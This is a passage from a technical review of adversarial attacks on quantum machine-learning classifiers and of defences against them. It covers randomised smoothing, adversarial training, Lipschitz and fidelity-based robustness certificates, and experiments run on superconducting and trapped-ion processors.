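Randomised smoothing is a classical defence whose guarantee doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. The operator adds normally distributed random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation s and the winning label gets a share P of the votes, no change to the input shorter than s · Φ⁻¹(P) can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.5 and a share of 90%, that distance is 0.64. The method needs many runs for each input, and stronger noise hides details that the classifier may need.

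*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (2020) derives robustness certificates from the theory of distinguishing quantum states. It also extends smoothing to quantum inputs by applying depolarising noise to the state before classification, but the analogy with classical smoothing is incomplete. A classical network responds nonlinearly to its input, so averaging its decisions over nearby inputs smooths its decision boundary. A quantum classifier's output is linear in the state, and depolarising noise only scales that output down, so the boundary of a balanced classifier doesn't move.

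Random rotations work differently. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise*, add them to the circuit and derive a certified bound, again through differential privacy. They support it with simulations that use noise from a seven-qubit IBM device. Their effect on an angle-encoded classifier is easy to see in its Fourier series. If each encoding angle x receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, a term cos(ωx) shrinks by

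exp(−ω²s²/2).

At s = 0.3, a term with frequency 2 keeps 84% of its size and one with frequency 6 keeps 20%. The one-qubit classifier has a single frequency, so its labels don't change. A re-upload classifier has many, and the noise suppresses the fast oscillations that let a tiny change in the data flip the label. This can make the classifier more robust, but it also suppresses any real detail those oscillations captured. Adding random numbers to the data before encoding has the same effect, so the noise doesn't have to be quantum, and Azimi and colleagues' classical control benefited from such noise just as much.

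A quantum computer could also count the votes faster. Measuring a vote share to a precision e takes about 1/e² ordinary runs, while quantum amplitude estimation needs about 1/e. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) uses this speedup. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024) notes that estimating the average over continuous noise always involves rounding the noise to a finite set of values. Winderl and colleagues left an earlier method of this type out of their comparison because it relies on quantum phase estimation, a subroutine that present hardware cannot run. Faster counting reduces the number of runs needed to obtain a certificate, but it does not make the classifier harder to fool.

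### What error correction would change

Du and colleagues suggest that a classifier that uses depolarising noise could do without error correction if no other noise is present. But most researchers expect practical quantum advantage to require error correction, as Pira and Rebentrost explain. Error correction would remove the noise on which the guarantee depends. With y = 0.5 and a remaining noise strength of one in a million, the privacy bound covers a trace distance of less than 0.0000004, while the margin still guarantees a distance of 0.25.

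If error correction removed the noise, an operator could add it back by applying random gates. There would be no reason to add global depolarising noise, since it leaves the labels unchanged and increases the number of shots needed. Error correction would remove any smoothing that local noise had provided, and the operator would have to replace it with random rotations or noise on the data. Error correction would not repair an adversarial image, because the altered image encodes into a valid quantum state. It would also let an attacker with access to the processor measure gradients with fewer shots.

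## Training and certifying robust quantum classifiers

Most adversarial examples still fool a quantum classifier when the hardware is noisy, so a designer who wants a robust classifier has to change the classifier itself. The designer can train it on adversarial examples or penalise it for reacting sharply to small changes in the input, but neither method proves that a given input is safe. That proof requires a certificate, a calculation that rules out every successful attack up to a stated size. Quantum classifiers are unusually easy to certify, but most certificates measure the size of an attack as a change to the quantum state, which the designer has to convert into a change to the original data, such as a photograph.

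### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the circuit's angles Θ to minimise the average loss over the N training examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after an attacker has done the worst permitted damage to each one:

min_Θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(xᵢ + δᵢ, cᵢ; Θ).

The inner maximisation is usually too hard to solve exactly, so designers approximate it with an attack. Lu, Duan and Deng draw a batch of training examples, compute an adversarial version of each against the current circuit, and take one gradient step that lowers the loss on the altered versions. They attack again after each step, because examples that fooled the circuit before may no longer fool it.

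Suppose the one-qubit classifier's training set has an input at 0.60 with label + and one at 1.10 with label −. With θ = 0, the boundary is at 0.785 and the classifier labels both inputs correctly, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can push the input at 0.60 across. Adversarial training shifts θ to about −0.065, which moves the boundary to 0.85, so the attacker can no longer push either input across. With a budget above 0.25, no value of θ protects both inputs, because training moves only the boundary and doesn't change the distance between the encoded states.

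Lu, Duan and Deng trained a ten-layer circuit on 20,000 images of handwritten digits and adversarial versions of them computed with three steps of BIM. They tested it on 2,000 other images. Accuracy on attacked images rose from zero, when the circuit's angles were still random, to above 98%. Accuracy on clean images also ended above 98%. Adding adversarial examples to the training set worked noticeably better than adding images with random noise.

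The test attack was the same as the training attack, and Lu, Duan and Deng warn that the classifier may do worse against a different one. They also expect adversarial training to help more against white-box attacks than black-box ones, because it can mask gradients. In their other experiments, three BIM steps of this size lowered the average fidelity to about 0.94. To withstand every change that lowers fidelity this much, a two-class circuit would have to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.74, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the classifier did.

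It is also unclear which digits they used. MNIST contains only 14,835 images of 1 and 9, so 20,000 images suggest the four-digit task. But their ordinary classifier reached only about 92% accuracy on clean images in that task, with a circuit four times as deep.

### A hybrid trained on attacks

*Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning* (Khatun and Usman, 2025) applies adversarial training to the hybrid model from the pair's 2024 study, in which a frozen ResNet-18 feeds six numbers into a six-qubit circuit. It uses FGSM for both training and testing. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, before and after adversarial training.

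| Dataset | Budget | Classical, before → after | Hybrid, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants and bees | 0.1 | 50.6 → 64.1 | 53.9 → 71.9 |
| Ants and bees | 0.3 | 45.8 → 59.1 | 47.5 → 67.8 |
| Road signs | 0.1 | 85.4 → 93.7 | 89.6 → 95.8 |
| Road signs | 1.0 | 58.7 → 89.5 | 60.4 → 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 50.1 → 85.8 | 50.9 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 49.2 → 80.8 | 50.0 → 85.0 |

Both models improved a great deal. The hybrid's lead was largest on ants and bees, where training at a budget of 0.3 also reduced its clean accuracy less, from 96.1% to 94.1%, compared with a drop from 94.7% to 86.9% for the classical model. But with about 150 test images, a lead of eight points under attack is only about one and a half standard errors.

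Khatun and Usman's comparison of model sizes is misleading. They count 108 trainable parameters for the quantum circuit and 1,026 for the classical baseline, but they leave out the trainable layer that compresses ResNet's 512 outputs into six numbers. That layer has about 3,000 parameters, so the hybrid model has roughly three times as many as the baseline.

The results at large budgets suggest that the attack was weak. A budget of 1.0 is the full range of a pixel, or about 57/255 if they normalised the images in the usual way for ResNet. The most robust classical model on the RobustBench leaderboard labels 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, so 85% at seven times that budget would be extraordinary. Before adversarial training, the hybrid's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 50% as the budget grew tenfold, although a competent attack should lower accuracy further with a larger budget.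 A model trained on a single-step attack can also learn to make that step misleading. PGD with several random starts would have been a better test.

Khatun and Usman describe the evidence on adversarial training as mixed. They cite the large gains that Lu, Duan and Deng found, but also a benchmark by West and colleagues in which adversarial training helped classical networks substantially and quantum classifiers only modestly.

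### A limit on the slope

Berberich, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Training robust and generalizable quantum models*, introduced the penalty on steep responses that Wendlinger and colleagues later borrowed. It rests on a Lipschitz bound, a number L for which

|y(x + δ) − y(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every input x and every change δ. The double bars denote Euclidean length. An input with output y then keeps its label under any change shorter than |y|/L.

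Their circuits consist of gates of the form

exp(−i(wⱼ·x + θⱼ)Hⱼ),

where the matrix Hⱼ fixes the kind of rotation, and the weights wⱼ and the offset θⱼ are trainable. The input can enter through as many gates as the designer likes. For such a circuit,

L = 2‖M‖ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖,

where M is the matrix of the final measurement, and the double bars around a matrix denote its largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

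The derivation starts by moving the input a tiny distance s, which changes the angle of gate j by at most ‖wⱼ‖s. The derivative of exp(−iφH) with respect to φ is −iH exp(−iφH), so the state vector just after the gate changes by at most ‖wⱼ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖s. Later gates preserve lengths, so they can't amplify this change. The contributions of all the gates add up to a change of at most s Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖ in the final state vector |ψ⟩. The output is ⟨ψ|M|ψ⟩, in which the state appears twice, so it changes by at most 2‖M‖ times as much. The offsets θⱼ drop out because they shift the angles without affecting how fast the angles change with the input.

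For the one-qubit classifier, the encoding is a single gate with w = 1 and ‖H‖ = 1, and the measurement has ‖M‖ = 1. This gives L = 2, which equals the steepest slope of cos 2x. For the three-qubit classifier with output cos 2x₁ · cos 2x₂ · cos 2x₃, the formula gives 6, but the true maximum is 2. Part of the excess comes from assuming that the same direction of change is worst for all three gates, although each gate encodes a different input. Accounting for this lowers the bound to 2√3, or about 3.5.

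The excess can be much larger in bigger circuits. *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning* (Berberich, Fellner and Holm, 2025) uses a four-qubit circuit that takes a chaotic series of 12 numbers and estimates the parameter of the equation that generated it. Each number enters through two rotations on every qubit, which makes 96 encoding gates. If all the weights were 1 and the gates were standard rotations with ‖H‖ = ½, the formula would give L = 96. Under that bound, an input change of about 0.02 could move the output across its whole range, from −1 to 1. The bound falls to 28 when it accounts for the fact that each gate encodes only one number.

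### What a smaller bound costs

To keep the bound low, Berberich and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss,

λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² ‖Hⱼ‖²,

where the designer chooses λ. They tested it in simulation on a simple task, deciding whether a point in a square lies inside a circle that covers half the area. The circuit had three qubits and three layers, and the training set had 200 points. They estimated accuracy under attack by trying 200 random changes on each of 1,000 test points and counting the worst result. With only two input numbers, this covers the permitted changes well enough to stand in for an attack, but it would not for an image with hundreds of pixels.

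With λ = 0.5 the bound was 3.67, so a point with the largest possible output, 1, is safe from any change smaller than 0.27. This classifier was less accurate on unaltered points than one trained without a penalty, but more accurate when large changes were allowed. A milder penalty, λ = 0.2, beat no penalty at almost every size of change, including very small ones, because it also reduced overfitting. In a separate test on 10,000 points, accuracy on unaltered points peaked at λ = 0.15 and then fell as the circuit became too smooth to follow the circle. In support of these results, Berberich and colleagues prove that the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data has an upper limit that shrinks as L does.

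A smaller bound doesn't always mean a more robust classifier. Suppose the one-qubit classifier multiplies its input by a weight w and adjusts θ to keep the boundary at 0.785. Reducing w from 1 to 0.1 raises the guaranteed distance |y|/L for an input at 0.20 from 0.46 to 0.58, but an attacker must still move that input by 0.585 to reach the boundary. The output also falls from 0.92 to 0.12, so the operator needs about 60 times as many shots to read the label equally reliably. In a circuit with several encoding gates, the penalty can increase the actual distance to the boundary, because smaller weights suppress the fast oscillations that place boundaries close to inputs.

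Berberich and colleagues also argue that encodings need trainable weights, because training can't change L when the weights are fixed. In their test, the fixed-encoding classifier had the highest bound and the lowest accuracy under large changes. But training can improve robustness even when the bound stays the same. In the earlier one-qubit example, adversarial training changed only θ and protected an input that had been vulnerable.

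### A certificate from hypothesis testing

A tighter guarantee follows from the limits on telling two quantum states apart. *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, by Maurice Weber and colleagues, starts from a task physicists have studied since the 1960s, in which someone measures a state to decide whether it is the clean state σ or an altered state ρ. A false alarm means calling the clean state altered, and a miss means calling the altered state clean. For any permitted rate of false alarms, the theory gives the lowest possible rate of misses.

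A classifier can serve as such a test. Suppose it assigns label A to the clean state with probability p. If we answer "clean" when the outcome is A and "altered" otherwise, the false-alarm rate is 1 − p and the miss rate is the probability that the altered state gets label A. No measurement can have a miss rate below the theoretical minimum for that false-alarm rate. If that minimum is above one half, A remains the most likely label for the altered state, whatever circuit the classifier uses.

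Weber and colleagues turn this into a condition on the fidelity F between the two states. With two classes it is the fidelity limit that applied to Lu, Duan and Deng's attacks, written with the label's probability p in place of the output y. A label with p > ½ is safe against every state with

F > ½ + √(p(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 the square root is 0.3, so the label is safe whenever the fidelity F is above 0.8. At a fidelity of 0.85, the altered pure state still gets label A with probability at least 0.57. At 0.75 the minimum drops to 0.44, and some classifier with p = 0.9 would mislabel the altered state.

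For pure states, a fidelity of 0.8 corresponds to a trace distance of 0.447. The guarantee from the margin, which Weber and colleagues and Dowling and colleagues both prove, covers trace distances only up to 0.40. This smaller limit is the right one when an attacker can send mixed states, because a mixed state at a trace distance of 0.40 can lie exactly on the decision boundary. The fidelity condition applies to both pure and mixed states.

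Weber and colleagues prove that their condition is optimal when the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels add to 1, as they always do with two classes. It is also optimal with more classes if the designer knows only that p is above one half. Optimal means that no weaker condition on the fidelity would guarantee robustness for every classifier with those probabilities.

They leave open whether their more general condition, which uses the probabilities p₁ of the likeliest label and p₂ of the runner-up separately, is optimal too. A bound in Guan and Ying (2026), in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, shows that it is not. By that bound, the label is safe as long as

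1 − F ≤ ½(√p₁ − √p₂)².

With two classes, this condition is the same as Weber and colleagues'. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, it allows 1 − F to reach 0.0127, while theirs allows 0.0105. Theirs is stricter because it combines the largest possible fall in p₁ with the largest possible rise in p₂, and a single change to the state can't achieve both when there are other classes.

### Certifying from measurements

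The operator never knows p exactly and has to estimate it from a finite number of shots. Weber and colleagues' procedure is to run the circuit n times, take the share of runs that gave the most frequent label, and subtract

√(ln(1/a) / 2n),

where a is the acceptable chance that the resulting certificate is wrong. If the reduced figure is above one half, it replaces p in the fidelity condition. Otherwise the operator issues no certificate.

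Suppose 90% of shots give label A and the operator accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. With 1,000 shots, the reduced probability is 0.84 and the required fidelity rises from 0.80 to 0.87. With 10,000 shots, the required fidelity is 0.82. The operator doesn't need to know the circuit or search for attacks.

An operator can also apply the same procedure in reverse, starting from a state that may have been altered. If the operator knows that its fidelity with the clean state is at least some value, they can check whether the clean state would have received the same label. This is useful for a state-preparation device with a known error, but less useful against an attacker, because the operator rarely has a reliable limit on how far the attacker moved the state.

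Classical randomised smoothing must add noise to produce the probabilities from which it calculates a certificate. Weber and colleagues point out that a quantum classifier already has such probabilities because measurement is random. A designer can therefore certify it without adding noise or retraining it to cope with noise.

### Verification software

Guan and Ying use their bound as a quick check in a program called VeriQR. The user supplies a circuit, a measurement, a set of correctly labelled input states and a threshold ε for 1 − F. The circuit can be in OpenQASM 2.0, a common text format for quantum programs. VeriQR can add noise such as random bit flips or depolarising noise, and by default it inserts random noise to make the model resemble a real device.

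For each input, the program calculates the probabilities of the labels and applies the quick check. If the bound is at least ε, the input passes. If it is smaller, the input may still be safe, so the program looks for the closest state that gets another label. For each rival label c, it minimises 1 − F(ρ, σ), where ρ is the clean input and σ the altered one, over all valid density matrices σ for which c is at least as likely as the original label. This is a semidefinite program, so standard algorithms find the true minimum. The smallest result over all rivals is the exact distance to the decision boundary. If that distance is below ε, the program returns the state it found as an adversarial example, which the user can add to the training set.

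VeriQR's final report gives the share of inputs that passed, under the name "robust accuracy". This share includes only inputs that the classifier originally labelled correctly, so a classifier that gets 60% of clean inputs right could score 100%.

In Guan and Ying's analysis, the worst-case running time of the exact calculation grows as N^6.5 for each input and rival label, where N = 2ⁿ is the dimension of the state space, so each extra qubit multiplies it by about 90. On a machine that performs a trillion steps per second, and ignoring constant factors, eight qubits would take over an hour and ten qubits more than a year. The quick check's running time grows at most as N⁵ in a simulation of a noisy circuit, so each extra qubit multiplies it by at most 32. Running the quick check first limits the exact calculation to the few inputs that need it.

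On hardware, the quick check needs only measured probabilities, so it could be applied to the largest circuit that Guan and Ying describe, which ran on 20 qubits of a superconducting processor. An exact calculation for 20 qubits would take about 10³⁹ steps. Attacks on the circuit came within about 0.003 of the bound on average.

For a noiseless circuit with a pure input and an ordinary measurement, the quick bound is exact, so the exact calculation is unnecessary. An attacker can split the state into a part that leads to the original label, a part that leads to the rival label, and a remainder. If the attacker makes the first two parts equally large and changes as little else as possible, the resulting state lies on the boundary and its 1 − F equals the bound.

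With noise, the quick bound and the exact calculation can differ. Suppose a noiseless two-class circuit gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so the boundary is at 1 − F = 0.20. Global depolarising noise of strength 0.5 lowers the measured probability to 0.7 but does not move the boundary. The quick bound falls to 0.04, while the exact calculation still gives 0.20 if it includes the correct noise model.

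Guan and Ying add that restricting the attacker to pure states makes the search a quadratic problem, and that such problems are NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all of them. This restriction causes no difficulty for a pure input. The search for each rival label has only one constraint besides normalisation, so the semidefinite programme always has a pure state among its best solutions.

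### From fidelity to pixels

How much an image's pixels can safely change depends on the encoding. With amplitude encoding, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε cannot lower the fidelity below 1 − (ε/r)², where r is the root-mean-square pixel value. With angle encoding on N qubits, the lowest fidelity is about exp(−Nε²) for small ε. For a two-class classifier, setting each expression equal to the fidelity that the certificate requires gives the largest safe change per pixel. The table uses the pixel values from the earlier comparison of encodings, with r = 0.33 for digits and 0.54 for CIFAR photographs.

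| Probability of the label | Required fidelity | Digit, amplitude | CIFAR photograph, amplitude | Digit, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.990 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.933 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 0.599 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.026 |

These figures are conservative because the nearest state with another label may not correspond to any image. Even when it does, reaching that image may require large changes to only some pixels, which a limit on each pixel makes harder. An exact search over pixels would determine whether any allowed change alters the label, but with angle encoding the problem loses the linearity that made the semidefinite programme easy to solve.

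A circuit that loads the data repeatedly has no single input state to which the certificate could apply. The designer can instead compare the final states just before measurement. By the argument behind Berberich and colleagues' bound, a change δ in the data turns the final state by an angle of at most

Σⱼ |wⱼ·δ| ‖Hⱼ‖.

The label is safe if the angle is below arccos √F, where F is the required fidelity. For the one-qubit classifier at x = 0.20, this limit is 0.585, the exact distance to the boundary, whereas the Lipschitz bound alone gave 0.46. For p = 0.9, the permitted angle is 0.46. A classifier built from the 96-gate circuit with weights of 1 would reach this limit if each of its 12 input numbers changed by just under 0.01.

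### Why classical networks are harder to certify

Guan and Ying note that exactly verifying robustness is NP-complete for the most common kind of classical network, whose units output zero for any negative total. Wendlinger and colleagues add that even computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a classical network is NP-hard. In practice, researchers use approximations, which may fail to certify safe inputs.

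Guan and Ying attribute the difference to the linearity of quantum mechanics. The computation their method needs grows only as a power of the dimension N, but N depends on how the image is encoded. It is close to the number of pixels with amplitude encoding, but 2 to the power of the number of pixels with one pixel per qubit, which would make exact certification of a photograph infeasible.

Restricted classical models are just as easy to certify. If a model compares a weighted sum of pixels with a threshold, an input's distance to the boundary is the difference between the sum and the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector. The quantum certificate also covers the classical quadratic formula that reproduces an amplitude-encoded classifier. Deep networks are hard to certify because they apply many nonlinear steps in a row, but those steps also let them recognise photographs so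 well.

A certificate also guarantees only that a label stays the same, and the label may be wrong. At the usual CIFAR perturbation budget of 8/255, a two-class amplitude-encoded classifier needs to assign a label a probability of only 0.56 for that label to be certified. But even the largest such classifier in West and colleagues' benchmark mislabelled almost one in five clean photographs of ships and trucks.

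## Attacks carried out on quantum processors

Most of the attacks and defences described so far were simulated on classical computers. A real processor never implements exactly the circuit its operator specifies, because gates make errors, qubits lose their states and calibrations drift. An attack computed on a simulated circuit might therefore fail on the physical one. A few groups have tested this with classifiers of 1 to 20 qubits, though they often still used a classical computer to compute the attack.

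### Medical scans on ten qubits

The first experiment, in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* by Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), used a chain of ten qubits on a 36-qubit superconducting chip. The qubits kept their energy for about 150 microseconds on average. When many gates ran at once, the average fidelity was above 99.94% for single-qubit gates and above 99.4% for two-qubit gates.

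The classifier's main task was to tell MRI scans of hands from MRI scans of breasts. It did not make diagnoses, although the paper's opening illustration shows an attack that turns a malignant scan into a benign one. The researchers shrank each scan to 16 × 16 pixels and loaded the pixels throughout the circuit, between the entangling gates. The circuit's 26 layers of single-qubit rotations have 260 angles in total. Each angle is the sum of a trainable number and a scaled pixel value, with zero replacing the pixel value in the four angles left over. The circuit also contains 36 CNOT gates. At the measured error rate of 0.72% for the underlying two-qubit gate, about 77% of runs complete all 36 without an error.

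Ren and colleagues trained the classifier on the chip itself, using the parameter-shift rule. Updating all 260 angles once, using 20 scans for each angle, takes 10,400 circuits, and each circuit needs many shots. After 20 updates, the classifier labelled 92% of the 500 training scans and 97% of the 100 test scans correctly.

On a classical computer, the researchers used the trained angles to simulate the circuit, calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changed the pixels step by step to raise the loss. They then ran 50 altered scans on the chip, which misclassified every one. A similar attack fooled a classifier that told handwritten 0s from 1s with 99% test accuracy.

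So the chip's noise did not stop attacks designed for a noiseless circuit. The experiment gives less evidence about how small a harmful change can be. Ren and colleagues describe the changes as almost imperceptible, but their algorithm takes a fixed number of steps without capping the total change, and they did not test random changes of the same size.

### Quantum states altered during preparation

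For the second task, the attacker's calculations also used the chip. Ren and colleagues prepared the ten qubits in an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s and let them interact for 400 nanoseconds. The pattern fades if the disorder V in the qubits' frequencies is weak compared with the coupling g between neighbours (the thermal phase), and survives if V/g is above 2 (the localised phase). The classifier had 150 trainable angles and learned to separate the two phases almost perfectly. The task was fairly easy because V/g was either below 1 or above 4, well away from the transition.

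The attacker applied three small rotations to each qubit after the qubits were prepared in the alternating pattern but before they interacted. That gave 30 angles to optimise, so each gradient required 60 circuits, compared with 512 for a 256-pixel scan. After the attack, the classifier mislabelled all ten localised states and five of the ten thermal states that it had previously labelled correctly. Accuracy on these 20 states fell from 100% to 25%, although the small sample gives a wide 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%. The original labels were still correct because they depend on V/g, which the attacker did not change.

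The limit on the attacker was loose, however. Each rotation could be as large as 0.5 radians, and two of the three turn the qubit about the same axis, so together they can tilt it by a full radian and lower its fidelity to 0.77. Doing this to all ten qubits lowers the fidelity of the whole state to 0.07, which makes it almost completely different from the original, and the interactions that follow do not bring it any closer. The actual changes may have been well below the limit. Ren and colleagues compared the states by each qubit's average measurement result instead of by fidelity, and found that the two phases still looked clearly different after the attack.

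### Adversarial training on the chip

Ren and colleagues then reset the scan classifier and retrained it on equal numbers of original and altered scans. After about 25 rounds, accuracy was close to 100% on both kinds. In one example, the retrained classifier correctly labelled a hand that the old one had labelled as a breast, and the output changed from −0.26 to +0.18.

They conclude that the retrained classifier is immune to attacks of the same type. But they computed the altered scans only once, against the original classifier, so the chip experiment tested whether those attacks transfer to the retrained one. In Lu, Duan and Deng's simulations, the attacker computed new examples after every training step. An attacker who knew the retrained classifier's angles could follow its gradient, and a margin of 0.18 gives little protection.

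### A benchmark on 20 qubits

*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* describes a larger experiment from 2025. Its classifiers ran on 20 qubits of a 72-qubit chip. The gates were noisier than those Ren and colleagues used, with an average error rate of about 1.9% for two-qubit gates. The circuit had 40 layers of gates and 181 trainable angles. One classifier distinguished handwritten Qs from Ts using 169 pixels of each image, and labelled 96% of test images correctly. The other recognised whether a 20-qubit cluster state, a type of entangled state, was "excited", meaning that it had been rotated by more than π/2 after it was prepared. This classifier made no errors on the test set.

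The researchers measured the attack's gradients on the processor. A full gradient for one letter would take 338 circuits, and shot noise would obscure many of its smaller entries. So they averaged the size of each pixel's gradient over 20 images and found that 15% of the pixels accounted for about 90% of the total. Their attack, Mask-FGSM, applies FGSM to only those pixels and needs about 50 circuits per image. In a simulation with 12 qubits, changing the most sensitive quarter of the pixels did almost as much damage as changing them all. For the cluster states, the gradients were largest for the rotations of eight qubits in the middle of the chain, so the attack changed only those rotations.

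For ten inputs from each task, the researchers increased the perturbation until the correct label's probability fell to one half. At that point, they measured the distance the state had moved, 1 − F, where F is the fidelity, and compared it with the certified bound calculated from the clean probabilities. The distance exceeded the bound by an average of 0.0030 for letters and 0.0033 for cluster states. They conclude that the bound is tight and the attack nearly optimal.

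This conclusion goes too far. According to the paper's supplement, F compares only the states of the output qubit, not the 20-qubit states that enter the classifier. For a single qubit, 1 − F is almost automatically close to the bound. Suppose the correct label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the qubit is a simple mixture of 0 and 1 both before and after the attack. Then 1 − F and the bound are both exactly 0.20, whether the attacker changed one pixel slightly or every pixel a lot. The small gap between them shows that the attack changed little about the output qubit apart from its probabilities. The input states must have changed at least as much as the output state, and possibly much more.

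Another problem with the cluster-state task is that the attack changes the rotations on eight of the 20 qubits, and the size of the rotations determines whether a state counts as excited. If the attack pushes them past π/2, the altered state is partly excited, so the new label may be reasonable.

Guan and Ying present the benchmark as physical validation of their verification method, but they describe the same experiment, which Guan co-authored, not a replication. They report that adversarial training raised the average certified bound of "critical samples", the 20% with the lowest bounds before retraining, by a factor of 4.22 for letters and 4.74 for cluster states. For small margins, the bound grows as the square of the margin, so the margins roughly doubled. Some improvement is likely even if retraining doesn't increase robustness in general, because inputs that happened to lie close to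 the old boundary will often lie further from a new one.

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered letters from 96% to 88%, while accuracy on altered ones reached 87%. Like Ren and colleagues, the researchers had generated the 200 altered samples for each task in advance. To explain the improvement, they show that retraining turns the gradient away from the perturbations used in training. A new attack would follow the new gradient, and the researchers describe adversarial training as "a patching mechanism against known attacks".

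### Did noise make the classifier more robust?

The benchmark's most striking claim is that the quantum classifier was over 64 times as robust as a classical network of similar size and accuracy, thanks to hardware noise. The figure comes from a robustness score based on the logit,

L = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to one of its two labels. The sensitivity S is the change in L divided by the size of the perturbation, as a fraction of the input's full range. An input's score is 1/(1 + e^S), and the classifier's score is the average over 200 inputs.

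The exponential turns a modest difference in sensitivity into a large difference in score. The quantum classifier scored 0.0089 on letters after ordinary training, so the classical network must have scored about 0.00014. If all inputs had the same sensitivity, S would be 4.7 for the quantum classifier and 8.9 for the classical network, less than a factor of two apart. The score also depends on confidence, not only robustness. Doubling the weights and bias of a classical network's last layer doubles every logit without changing any label, yet it would reduce a score of 0.0089 more than a hundredfold.

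Noise affects the score in a similar way. The researchers model it as depolarising noise that multiplies every output y by the same factor u, and they prove that this lowers the sensitivity S. For an input with y = 0.8 and S = 4.7, a factor of u = 0.5 lowers the output to 0.4 and the sensitivity to 1.0, which raises the score thirtyfold, from 0.009 to 0.27. But exactly the same perturbations flip the label, because scaling every output by the same factor leaves every label unchanged, as with the noise that Du and colleagues studied. The researchers acknowledge that noise makes the circuit less responsive to every change in the input, and they call this effect gradient masking.

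The paper also relies on the noiseless simulations described earlier, in which the models had matched parameter counts and neither type was consistently better. The quantum models scored between 0.040 and 0.105, and the classical ones between 0.062 and 0.103. The quantum classifier scored 0.33 on the processor, and the paper calls this contrast compelling evidence for the role of noise.

But the classifier scored 0.33 only after adversarial training. With ordinary training, it scored 0.0089 on the same noisy processor, lower than every noiseless model in the simulations. If the simulated models also had ordinary training, the comparison suggests that noise lowers the score. If they had adversarial training, the circuits still differed in size, with three qubits in the simulation and 20 on the processor. A classical network with 167 parameters also scored 0.075 in the simulations, while one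 of the same size scored about 0.00014 in the 64-fold comparison. Something other than noise evidently changed the score by a factor of about 500.

The experiment therefore does not establish that noise made the classifier harder to fool. A better test would attack both the noisy 20-qubit circuit and a noiseless simulation of the same trained circuit, using the same budgets. An ordinary computer can run that simulation. Comparing the share of labels that stay unchanged in each version would show whether noise helps.

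### Experiments with trapped ions

Jin and colleagues ran their classifier for handwritten 0s and 1s on a single barium ion. The classifier works like a small convolutional network in which each unit is a one-qubit circuit that reads a patch of the image. The circuits are never entangled with one another, so one ion can run them in turn and a classical program can easily reproduce them. On 100 test images, accuracy was 92% without an attack and 88% with one, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. Accuracy in noiseless simulation was 98%, so running on a real ion seems to have reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

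The genetic algorithm behind the attack started from 200 random images, kept those that best combined a wrong label with a resemblance to the original digit, and recombined and altered them for up to 500 rounds. It needed only the classifier's output probabilities. In simulation, the same method reduced the accuracy of a simpler classifier from 99.6% to 45%. But it has to search 784 pixels without a gradient, so a stronger attack might have done better against the convolutional design. An attacker who knew the weights could calculate the gradient, because the classifier's published formulas contain only smooth steps. Jin and colleagues nevertheless consider gradient attacks impossible, on the grounds that the classifier is not differentiable.

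Brügmann, Herr and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier without changing its input data. They targeted a four-qubit version of the classifier for bar symbols that Wendlinger and colleagues had used. It received 16 numbers per image, each loaded three times, and labelled 87.5% of test images correctly in simulation. It ran on every other ion in part of a chain built by the company AQT, while the attacker controlled the ions in between. A laser beam aimed at one ion also spills a little light onto its neighbours and rotates them slightly. The attacker used this effect, a form of crosstalk, to rotate the classifier's qubits by chosen amounts.

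The researchers first computed adversarial examples with PGD in a noiseless simulation, assuming full knowledge of the trained model. They then worked out which rotations of the attacker's ions would have the same effect. From their measurements, they estimated that an ion turns by about 1% of its neighbour's rotation. So to shift one of the classifier's angles by 0.1 radians, the attacker has to rotate the ions on both sides by 5 radians each, at the right moment. A single pulse can rotate an ion by at most π, so this takes two pulses per ion. Finally, the researchers ran the rotations on the real device alongside the classifier.

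The hardware limits this attacker to one of the three copies of each number, because the other two enter the circuit through rotations about the z-axis, which AQT's device carries out in software, without a laser pulse. The attack therefore produces a circuit that no altered image could produce. The attacker's control is also imprecise. The researchers used a crosstalk value of 1% throughout, but their estimates ranged from 0.6% to 1.6% for all but the smallest test rotations, where they were much higher. They estimated crosstalk from how often a neighbouring ion ended up in state 1, which gives the size of the unwanted rotation but not its direction.

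This is the only one of these experiments in which the attacker physically disturbed someone else's running classifier. It assumes a great deal of access, however, because the attacker needs the trained model, a program running at the same time on neighbouring ions, and precise timing. The researchers had no power measurements from the real device, so they used simulated ones to show how an attacker might learn the timing.

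### Limits shared by the experiments

| Task | Qubits | Numbers describing each input | How the attacker found the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or breast | 10 superconducting | 256 | Gradients from a classical simulation |
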